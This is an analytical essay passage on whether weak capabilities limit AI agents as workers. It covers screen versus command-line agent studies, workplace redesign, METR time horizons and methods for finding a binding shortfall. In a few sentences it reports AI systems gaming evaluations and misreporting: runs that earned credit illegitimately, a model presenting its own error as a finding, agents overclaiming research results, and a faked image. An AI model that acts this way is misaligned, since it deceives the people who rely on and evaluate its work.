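Computer use is a good test of redesign because software can often be operated in more than one way. Hendrycks and colleagues' view that weak visual reasoning limits agents should hold for an agent that works from screenshots and uses a mouse and keyboard. But an agent can also type commands or use a programming interface, through which one program sends instructions to another. The Decoder's *Microsoft finds API agents are faster but GUI agents more flexible* gives an example in which one agent schedules a meeting with a single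 function call, while another has to open the calendar, find the right screen and fill in the form.

A third option is to give the agent a text description of the screen. Many programs produce an accessibility tree, a structured list of the screen's buttons, fields and labels, which screen-reading software uses to help blind people. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that agents can work from these trees or from screenshots when an application's programming interface is incomplete or closed to them.

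Two studies from 2026 each gave the same desktop tasks to agents that used the screen and agents that used commands. *OpenComputer* used 343 tasks in 14 applications, chosen because they could be done either way. Its command-line agent could use ready-made commands for each application and also write its own scripts. *GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues) used 440 tasks in 18 applications and allowed its command-line agent to use only ready-made commands.

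| Study | Model | Success by screen | Success by commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| *OpenComputer* | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.0% | 67.2% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.1% | 25.2% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.9% | 24.3% |
| Zhou and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 24.3% |
| Zhou and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | Not tested | 48.2% |

Using the screen worked better than using commands in every direct comparison, the opposite of what one would expect if poor vision were the main problem. Commands were much faster, though. In *OpenComputer*, Sonnet 4.6 averaged 141 seconds per task with commands and 622 seconds with the screen.

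Commands did badly in the second study mainly because many of the necessary ones were missing. The ready-made set could satisfy only 37.6% of the conditions that the tests checked. When Zhou and colleagues added the missing commands, the success rate with commands rose from 48.2% to 69.3%, above the best result using the screen. They treat this as an upper limit because they used the tests to identify the missing commands. A firm would instead have to find the gaps by watching its agent fail.

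Zhou and colleagues also classified 80 command-line failures and 80 screen failures. Gaps or faults in the commands caused 93.8% of the command-line failures. Of the screen failures, 38.7% came from not finding the right menu or control, and 61.3% came from procedural mistakes, such as doing things in the wrong order or stopping too early. Better vision would probably have helped more with finding menus and controls than with avoiding procedural mistakes.

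*Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) found that on a set of 45 phone tasks, every command-line agent beat every screen agent. The command-line agents took 10.7 steps on average, and the screen agents took 18.6. The researchers designed these tasks to favour commands, so the result doesn't show which approach is better in general. But no screen agent completed more than 11% of the tasks that involved several apps. The researchers suspect that the screen agents lost track of information when they saw only one screenshot at each step. If so, this was partly a failure of memory.

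The choice of route can also make very little difference. *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) tested Google's Gemini Flash models on four kinds of task, such as navigating a building and locating a drawer handle in a 3D scan. The models gave their instructions either by clicking and typing or through a programming interface. Scores for the two routes differed by at most four points, and each route scored higher on two of the four kinds of task. The tasks are visual with either route, so the test compares two ways of acting and doesn't show that an agent can do without sight.

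### When only the screen will do

Some information is available only as an image. *CUA-SWE* (Wang, Liang et al., 2026) tested models on 105 software repair tasks, once with access to the code alone and once with the running application's screen as well. The code-only agents could still run programs and read their output. The table gives the results for GPT-6 Astra.

| Type of software | Code only | Code and screen |
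|---|---|---|
| Web | 27.8% | 66.7% |
| Games | 17.2% | 37.9% |
| Operations (running and monitoring services) | 0% | 80.0% |
| Mobile | 0% | 55.0% |

The gains came mostly from tasks whose requirements were in drawings or other material inside the application. In one task, the agent had to work out 23 connections between gears to make them turn as a drawing specified. Adding the screen made almost no difference on average when the instructions and code already described what the software should do.

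Here a missing route clearly produced a zero, but the case also suggests a redesign. The agent needed the screen because the specification was in a drawing, and whoever made the drawing could have listed the 23 gear connections in a text file instead. An employer can make that change in its own documents, but it has less control over drawings from customers.

Meanwhile, agents have become much better at using the screen. On OSWorld, the test of computer use that Amodei cited, the best score was initially about 12%, compared with 72.4% for people. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* gives 38.1% for OpenAI's first Computer-Using Agent. By August 2026, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), Claude Fable 5 had reached 86.0% on a revised version of the test, without using an accessibility tree or code. The versions differ, so the comparison is rough, but the revisions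 are unlikely to explain such a large improvement. A firm that paid in 2025 to let its agent work without the screen might not have needed to a year later, although its agent would probably still be faster.

Developers increasingly combine the routes. *ClawGUI* (2026) describes a phone assistant that uses commands where they exist and the screen elsewhere. *A Decade in a Day* (2026) describes software interfaces built for agents, with tested commands, separate ways to read a document's state, and error messages an agent can act on.

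### Bringing the shelves to the pickers

Companies redesigned warehouse work around a missing physical ability long before language models. In the 2000s, robots could drive reliably across a prepared floor, but they couldn't reliably pick a paperback or a tube of toothpaste out of a crowded bin. Kiva Systems, an American company founded in 2003, built robots that left the picking to people. The robots drove under movable shelves, lifted them and carried them to workers at fixed stations. Amazon bought the company for $775 million in 2012 and designed warehouses around its robots.

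In a conventional warehouse, pickers spend much of their time walking between shelves. Kiva's robots took over the walking and left the picking to people, so they were very useful despite having almost no ability at picking, the most obvious skill in the job. The price Amazon paid for Kiva shows that it expected a lot from the system, but it doesn't measure how much faster the pickers became.

Besides Kiva robots, the warehouse needed movable shelves, a floor reserved for the machines, and software to decide which shelf should go where. A Kiva robot sent into an ordinary warehouse to replace one picker would have been useless. The redesigned warehouse still needed people to pick items, because the robots couldn't.

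### What redesign costs

The firm that would benefit from a redesign often can't make it alone. If an accounting program lacks a command, its maker can add one and spread the cost over thousands of customers, but a firm with its own program has to pay the whole cost. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) repeats a 2018 estimate that 60% to 80% of business workflows can be reached only through graphical interfaces. Some of the programs involved will have gained other interfaces since then, but the estimate suggests that adding commands could take considerable work.

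Handing a weak step to a person costs money too. One worker has to explain what has been done and why, and the next has to learn it. Demirer and colleagues give the example of a professor who wipes the board during a lecture. Someone on a lower wage could do it, but finding that person and explaining what to wipe would take longer than wiping it. In their numerical example, dividing three tasks among three specialists costs 9 units if hand-offs are free and 18.5 if they aren't. AI might make hand-offs cheaper by writing the summary for the next worker, so their model doesn't predict whether jobs will become broader or narrower.

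A redesign may also demand more of workers' attention, because someone has to catch the AI's mistakes. In the model, the person checking a chain always recognises a failure. Suppose instead that she misses one in ten flawed results. If the AI does only step 3 of the main example, at which it succeeds 90% of the time, about 1% of the results she accepts will be wrong. If it does all three steps as a chain, about 22% will be wrong, because she has many more failures to catch. At that error rate, the chain would be a very poor choice for most firms, even though it saves more than half of her time.

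Checking work from the screen can miss a lot. *OpenComputer* compared two automatic checks with human verdicts on 120 completed tasks. A program that inspected the application's state matched the human verdicts on 113 tasks, while a language model that looked at screenshots matched them on only 95. The model could miss, for example, that two entries had been typed into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighbouring cells. But it is hard to write a program that can tell whether an arrow in a diagram connects the right boxes.

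Using a chain also means assuming that a failed attempt does no harm. This is reasonable for a draft report, which the worker can throw away, but not for an email to a client or a payment to a supplier. An employer can sometimes redesign the work slightly by adding an approval step before anything leaves the firm. This isn't possible in a live negotiation, because the other side hears the offer as soon as the system makes it.

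Jobs are hardest to redesign when the missing ability affects nearly every step, as it does for Patel's video editor. Patel could write down his preferences or approve each clip, but he would be doing much of the work he wanted to delegate. Splitting the account manager's job would mean repeatedly explaining the client to the person or AI doing the other half.

### The drop-in standard

By definition, a drop-in remote worker does a job that has not been redesigned for it. The firm does not add software commands for the system, copy drawings into text files or move the difficult steps to the end of the process. If the existing job requires an ability, the system must either have that ability or find its own way to produce the same result. This standard therefore makes the third premise much harder to reject and weakest-link reasoning stronger.

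A very low score on one ability still doesn't automatically rule a system out of a job. The system may have a workaround, such as keeping notes or writing a script, that changes nothing for its colleagues. The job may also never require the weak ability, as with the contract drafter who knows no French. The risk grows with the number of jobs the system is supposed to fill. If it must be able to do any remote job, some will require French and others a year of getting to know a client. A very low score on any ability that remote work uses will then rule it out of at least one job.

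The standard also depends on what counts as a change. Employers train new people, introduce them to colleagues and give them equipment, so it would be unfair to fail an AI system for needing a handbook and access to the firm's files. A sensible version of the standard would allow the system whatever the firm gives any new employee, such as a week of explanations, but not a new page of instructions every morning for a year.

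An employer can choose whichever arrangement of the work is best, so a missing ability makes an AI system useless only if it spoils every worthwhile arrangement. In the three-step example, the work takes 39 units entirely by hand. An AI that always failed at step 2 could not take over the job, but it could still do step 3 and reduce the total to 35.4, a saving of about 9%. Its failure at step 2 would still be the binding constraint on its usefulness, since raising its success rate there from zero to 30% would reduce the total to 15.6, provided that the worker caught every mistake. Even with that improvement, the AI would not be a drop-in worker, because somebody would have to check about four attempts for every one that succeeded.

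## How to find out which shortfall is binding

If a system's lowest score strictly caps its performance, performance shouldn't rise while that score stays at zero. GPT-4 had four zeros in Hendrycks and colleagues' profile and GPT-5 still had one, so a strict minimum implies that GPT-5 can do no more than GPT-4.

### Time horizons

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR, the evaluator that studied Anthropic's research, introduced a measure that can test this prediction. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. For most of the tasks, METR paid professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do the work and timed them. It runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve for how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task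 length at which the curve crosses 50%.

METR estimated GPT-4's time horizon at a few minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists GPT-5's at about 2 hours 17 minutes, more than twenty times as long, although the two models have the same lowest score. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a web page that tracks these estimates, lists Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, at about 12 hours.

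The latest models have no reliable time-horizon figure. METR warns that its tasks can't accurately measure horizons above 16 hours, and as of October 2026 its list left out most of the newer leading models. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure.

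The older figures are rough too. METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026 and re-estimated 14 models on it, but the new estimates were generally within the old margins of error (METR, 2026). According to Metavert, reviewers also rejected at least 16% of the runs that had counted as successes on tasks longer than eight hours, because the model had earned the credit illegitimately. Neither problem is nearly large enough to explain a rise from minutes to hours.

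The time horizons therefore refute a literal cap. If the zero for memory storage is taken as exact, they also count against every combining rule with an elasticity of 1 or less, because those rules give GPT-5 zero overall too.

A looser version of the weakest-link view is still possible. GPT-5 reasons much better than GPT-4, so weak reasoning may have held GPT-4 back, and memory would become the main limit only after developers had fixed the reasoning. But time horizons kept rising after GPT-5, about fivefold with Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 has no official memory score, though any model with fixed weights would presumably still get zero in a new session without its notes.

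METR's tasks also leave out most work that depends on memory. They are self-contained, and METR compares the models with someone who knows little about the project, such as a new hire or a freelancer, rather than someone who has spent a year learning the job. Some tasks require the model to remember what it has already tried, for example when fixing one bug reveals another, but it can keep those attempts in its context window. METR's results are therefore compatible with the view that the weakest of the abilities a job requires limits how well a model does it. Missing memory could still limit how well models do longer or less self-contained jobs.

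Poor results on year-long jobs wouldn't prove that memory was responsible. METR notes that real jobs also involve other people and have goals that a program can't score. The agents it tested did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic checks. An agent that fails at a year-long job might be failing for these reasons.

Task length doesn't explain all the failures even within METR's tests. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. These tasks must also differ in some way other than length that affects whether GPT-5 succeeds.

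### Supplying one ability at a time

A better test is to keep the model and the job the same and supply one missing ability at a time. For example, a complete record of past decisions can replace memory, and a person can type out documents that the model misreads. The binding shortfall is the one whose removal improves results the most.

Suppose an AI system scores 0 for memory, 40 for vision and 70 for reasoning. It prepares 100 monthly reports for a firm's clients, and 50 are acceptable. The other 50 fail for these reasons:

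- 3 lack only a decision from an earlier session
- 22 contain only misread receipts
- 10 contain only faulty reasoning
- 5 contain misread receipts and lack an earlier decision
- 10 contain misread receipts and faulty reasoning

The firm then repeats the work with three kinds of help. It gives the system a complete record of earlier sessions, has a clerk type out the receipts, or has an accountant do the difficult reasoning. If each kind of help works perfectly, the results are:

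| Help supplied | Acceptable reports |
|---|---|
| None | 50 |
| Record only | 53 |
| Typed receipts only | 72 |
| Accountant only | 60 |
| Record and typed receipts | 80 |
| Record and accountant | 63 |
| Typed receipts and accountant | 92 |
| All three | 100 |

Memory has the lowest score, but improving it gives the smallest gain because few of the reports depend on an earlier session. It is still a binding constraint, since three reports that would otherwise fail succeed when only the record is supplied. A firm that can afford only one improvement should pay for the typing instead.

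The gain from a record also depends on what the firm has already fixed. Adding the record rescues three reports at first, but eight once the receipts are typed. A shortfall that hardly matters this year could therefore matter more after developers improve something else, even if the job stays the same.

### Shortfalls that have to be removed together

Now suppose that every report needs both a format agreed in an earlier session and figures from a scanned receipt, and that the system can supply neither. No report is acceptable. A complete record corrects only the format, and typed receipts correct only the figures, so either change alone leaves the total at zero. With both changes, 80 reports are acceptable.

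Testing one ability at a time would suggest that neither shortfall matters. Strictly speaking, neither is binding, because removing either one alone achieves nothing. A firm that tried the two remedies in separate years might wrongly give up on both.

The firm can catch this by also starting with all the help in place and withdrawing one kind at a time. In the second example, withdrawing either kind reduces the total from 80 to zero. In the first example, withdrawing the record lowers the total by 8 reports, the accountant by 20, and the typed receipts by 37. With ten kinds of help, adding each one alone and then withdrawing each one alone takes 22 trials, including the trials with no help and with all of it, while testing every combination would take 1,024.

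Small gains are also hard to detect. If the firm ran 100 reports without the record and a different 100 with it, chance alone would produce a gap of seven points or more about a third of the time. The firm would need about 2,200 reports in each group for a true gain of three points to be twice the typical chance difference. It would need fewer if it ran the same reports with and without the record.

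Supplying only one ability can also be difficult. A clerk who types out a receipt may correct a mistake on it, and someone who picks out last month's relevant messages has already decided what matters. Continual learning is the hardest ability to supply, because nobody has a complete record of what an experienced video editor knows about a client. The nearest substitute is to let the editor answer the system's questions and correct its early choices. If the work improved, the gain would come from her judgement as well as from what she had learned about the client.

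### Studies that come close

Several experiments from 2026 each measured how much one kind of help improved results on one set of tasks. Zhou and colleagues added missing software commands, Walters and colleagues turned search on and off, and Asawa and colleagues did the same with saved experience. None of them compared several kinds of help on the same tasks, so their results can't be used to rank the shortfalls.

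He and colleagues came closest because they gave a model exactly the relevant passages from a user's history, which showed the most that better memory could achieve.

Results on paid work are harder to interpret. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings, animations and web applications, and measures the share they complete to a professional standard. Import AI (2026) reports that the best result rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026, achieved by Claude Fable 5. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%.

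The tools, as well as the models, changed between the two dates. The Decoder reports that the July agents could operate graphical programs directly, and that a second agent criticised each piece of work so that the first could revise it. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, explains that the index now runs each model with the strongest available software for its family. This is a sensible way to find out what current systems can do, but it doesn't show how much of the rise came from better models, control of the screen or the critic. Running Fable 5 with neither aid, with each one alone and with both would separate the effects of the two aids.

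Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tried to isolate the ability to learn. Its EBR-bench has models play a complex board game to see whether they improve with experience. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) said the results suggest that AI struggles to learn from experience. The results are useful evidence that the weakness is real, but they don't measure how much more work a model would do without it.

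### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

Epoch AI has also tested whether models can do its employees' jobs. In February 2026, its researcher Anson Ho gave AI agents some of his own tasks, and they failed all of them. Epoch then assembled a larger set. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October version as 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, writing short research reports and designing research projects. Each model received its own workspace and Google account, and roughly the information a new hire would get. Each model had one attempt at each task and no human help.

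*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that Epoch AI sets for its employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a November test of six models, none of which met the full standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. The index would have been a poor guide to which model did this work better.

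The faults that the two articles describe are mostly faults of judgement:

| Fault | Could a perfect memory of earlier sessions have prevented it? |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra set a limit on output too low, so that 22% of runs in an experiment gave no answer, and then reported this as a finding about the models | Probably not, because the evidence of the mistake was in its own results |
| Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart | Probably not, because it had many examples of Epoch AI's style |
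| Models reused existing ideas in research tasks | Probably not |
| Models relied on their first attempts | Probably not, because they could have revised within the session |
| Models struggled to pick out the key findings | Probably not, if the findings were in front of them |
| Models preferred their own output to better human work | Not directly, though past corrections might have helped |

None of these is clearly a failure to recall something from an earlier session. Other shortfalls would have stopped the models on these tasks even with perfect memory, so the last premise of the weakest-link inference looks false here. This fits Greenblatt's objection that models fail at short software tasks for reasons other than an inability to learn on the job.

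But the tests gave long-term memory very little chance to matter. A model got the information a new hire would have and made a single attempt, so it had no earlier work to forget. A human designer might also produce a cluttered chart in her first week, hear from an editor that it was too busy, and never do it again. If models can't learn from corrections in this way, a lack of long-term memory could become the main limit by the sixth month, even though it isn't in the first week. Epoch AI could test this by giving a model a file of past corrections and repeating the tasks, or by giving it the feedback a new employee would get over several months.

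Which shortfall is binding also depends on the pass standard. Hong and colleagues stress that work meeting 65% of the requirements is still a failed task, which a person would have to check and repair. Suppose a draft fails seven of twenty requirements and a perfect memory would fix four of them. Its score would rise from 65% to 85%, but Epoch AI would still reject it. Memory is therefore a binding constraint on the score but not on whether the draft passes. The score better indicates whether the system is useful to somebody who will finish the work, while the pass-or-fail result better indicates whether it can do the job alone.

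### Explaining failures afterwards

Most firms won't run controlled trials, but will look at what went wrong and try to name the cause. Sobel (2026), in *Fable 5.2 vs Fable 5.1*, gives an example from Snorkel AI, which sells data for training and testing models. On 26 programming tasks, Fable 5.2 succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 53% for Fable 5.1, and what Sobel calls "mid-run terminal failures" nearly vanished. Those failures may well have been what held Fable 5.1 back. But Fable 5.2 probably differs in other ways too, and some of the runs that broke off might have failed later for a different reason even if they had continued. The gain is also only about five tasks.

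Many failure labels describe the bad result without identifying the missing ability. In a comment on Hong and colleagues' article, a reader called Foundation's Edge cites the original Remote Labor Index results, in which 45.6% of failures were work below a professional standard and 35.7% were incomplete or malformed files. The reader concludes that "readiness tracks the floor", meaning the lowest scores in a profile. The figures don't support that conclusion over others, since a video can be incomplete because the agent forgot part of the brief, couldn't operate the editing program or stopped too early.

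An AI system isn't a dependable source for the explanation either. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether agents could invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of that method's improvement, after experiments that used thousands of dollars of computing. Owen and Bye warn in the subtitle that AI "will claim otherwise". A separate AI judge can also miss faults. The Center for AI Safety describes a faked image from GPT-5.5 that a judge could catch only by opening the 3D project and inspecting the shapes. A judge that can't reliably operate the software won't do that.

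A firm can learn more by replaying its failures than by labeling them. If an assistant used the wrong format, the firm can state the right one at the start of a new session and run the task several times, with and without that sentence. If the errors appear without the sentence and disappear with it, missing information was the cause. If they persist with it, the assistant would have made them even with a perfect memory. This version of the one-at-a-time test takes less work but covers only the tasks that failed.

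Users' complaints are weaker evidence. "It forgot what I told it" may describe a system that had the instruction in its context window and ignored it. People may also get used to pasting in a page of background every morning and stop thinking of it as a fault, whereas an invented court case is hard to overlook. Amodei's remark that programmers rarely complain about Claude Code's unfamiliarity with their code could mean that reading the code solves the problem, or that programmers have learned to explain things first. Measuring how long they spend explaining would help distinguish the two.

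Adoption surveys are even less direct evidence of which shortfall is binding. If law firms use AI less than software companies do, the cause could be AI's lack of memory, but it could also be confidentiality rules, the consequences of a mistake or the lack of a program that can check the answer. High adoption doesn't show that memory is unimportant, because firms may be using AI only for work that doesn't need it. Surveys could be more useful if they asked firms which tasks they tried to hand over to AI, what they had to add to make that work and which trials they abandoned.

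### Jobs that never enter the records

A record of AI failures covers only the jobs people gave to an AI system. They choose those jobs partly by guessing what it can do, so the weaknesses everyone knows about may hardly appear in the record. For example, a log of AI errors won't include the transcripts that Patel gave to a person instead of a model.

This can reverse the apparent order of the shortfalls. Suppose a firm has 100 self-contained jobs and 100 that depend on a long relationship with a client. An AI system would fail at 20 of the self-contained jobs because it misreads documents, and at 80 of the client jobs because it lacks memory of the client. The firm suspects this, so it hands over 90 self-contained jobs and only 10 client jobs. If those are typical of their kinds, it sees 18 failures from misreading and 8 from missing memory. Memory accounts for 31% of the recorded failures,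 but it would account for 80% if the firm handed over everything.

A record can also understate how useful AI is if testers remove the tasks it has solved. Hong and colleagues removed a simple charting task from their set because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. Removing solved tasks keeps a test difficult, but it also makes it less surprising that AI didn't fully succeed at any of the remaining tasks. Firms may similarly stop thinking of a routine step as part of the job once a machine does it.

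An employer who wants to avoid both errors could pick jobs at random from everything the staff did last year, including work that already runs automatically and work that nobody would consider giving to a machine. The employer should sample whole projects or client accounts rather than single afternoons, because afternoons would again leave out most of what an account manager learns over a year. It could then try each kind of help on that sample. Where a real trial would put a client at risk, it could run the system alongside the account manager for several months without letting it send anything, and compare its proposed replies with hers.
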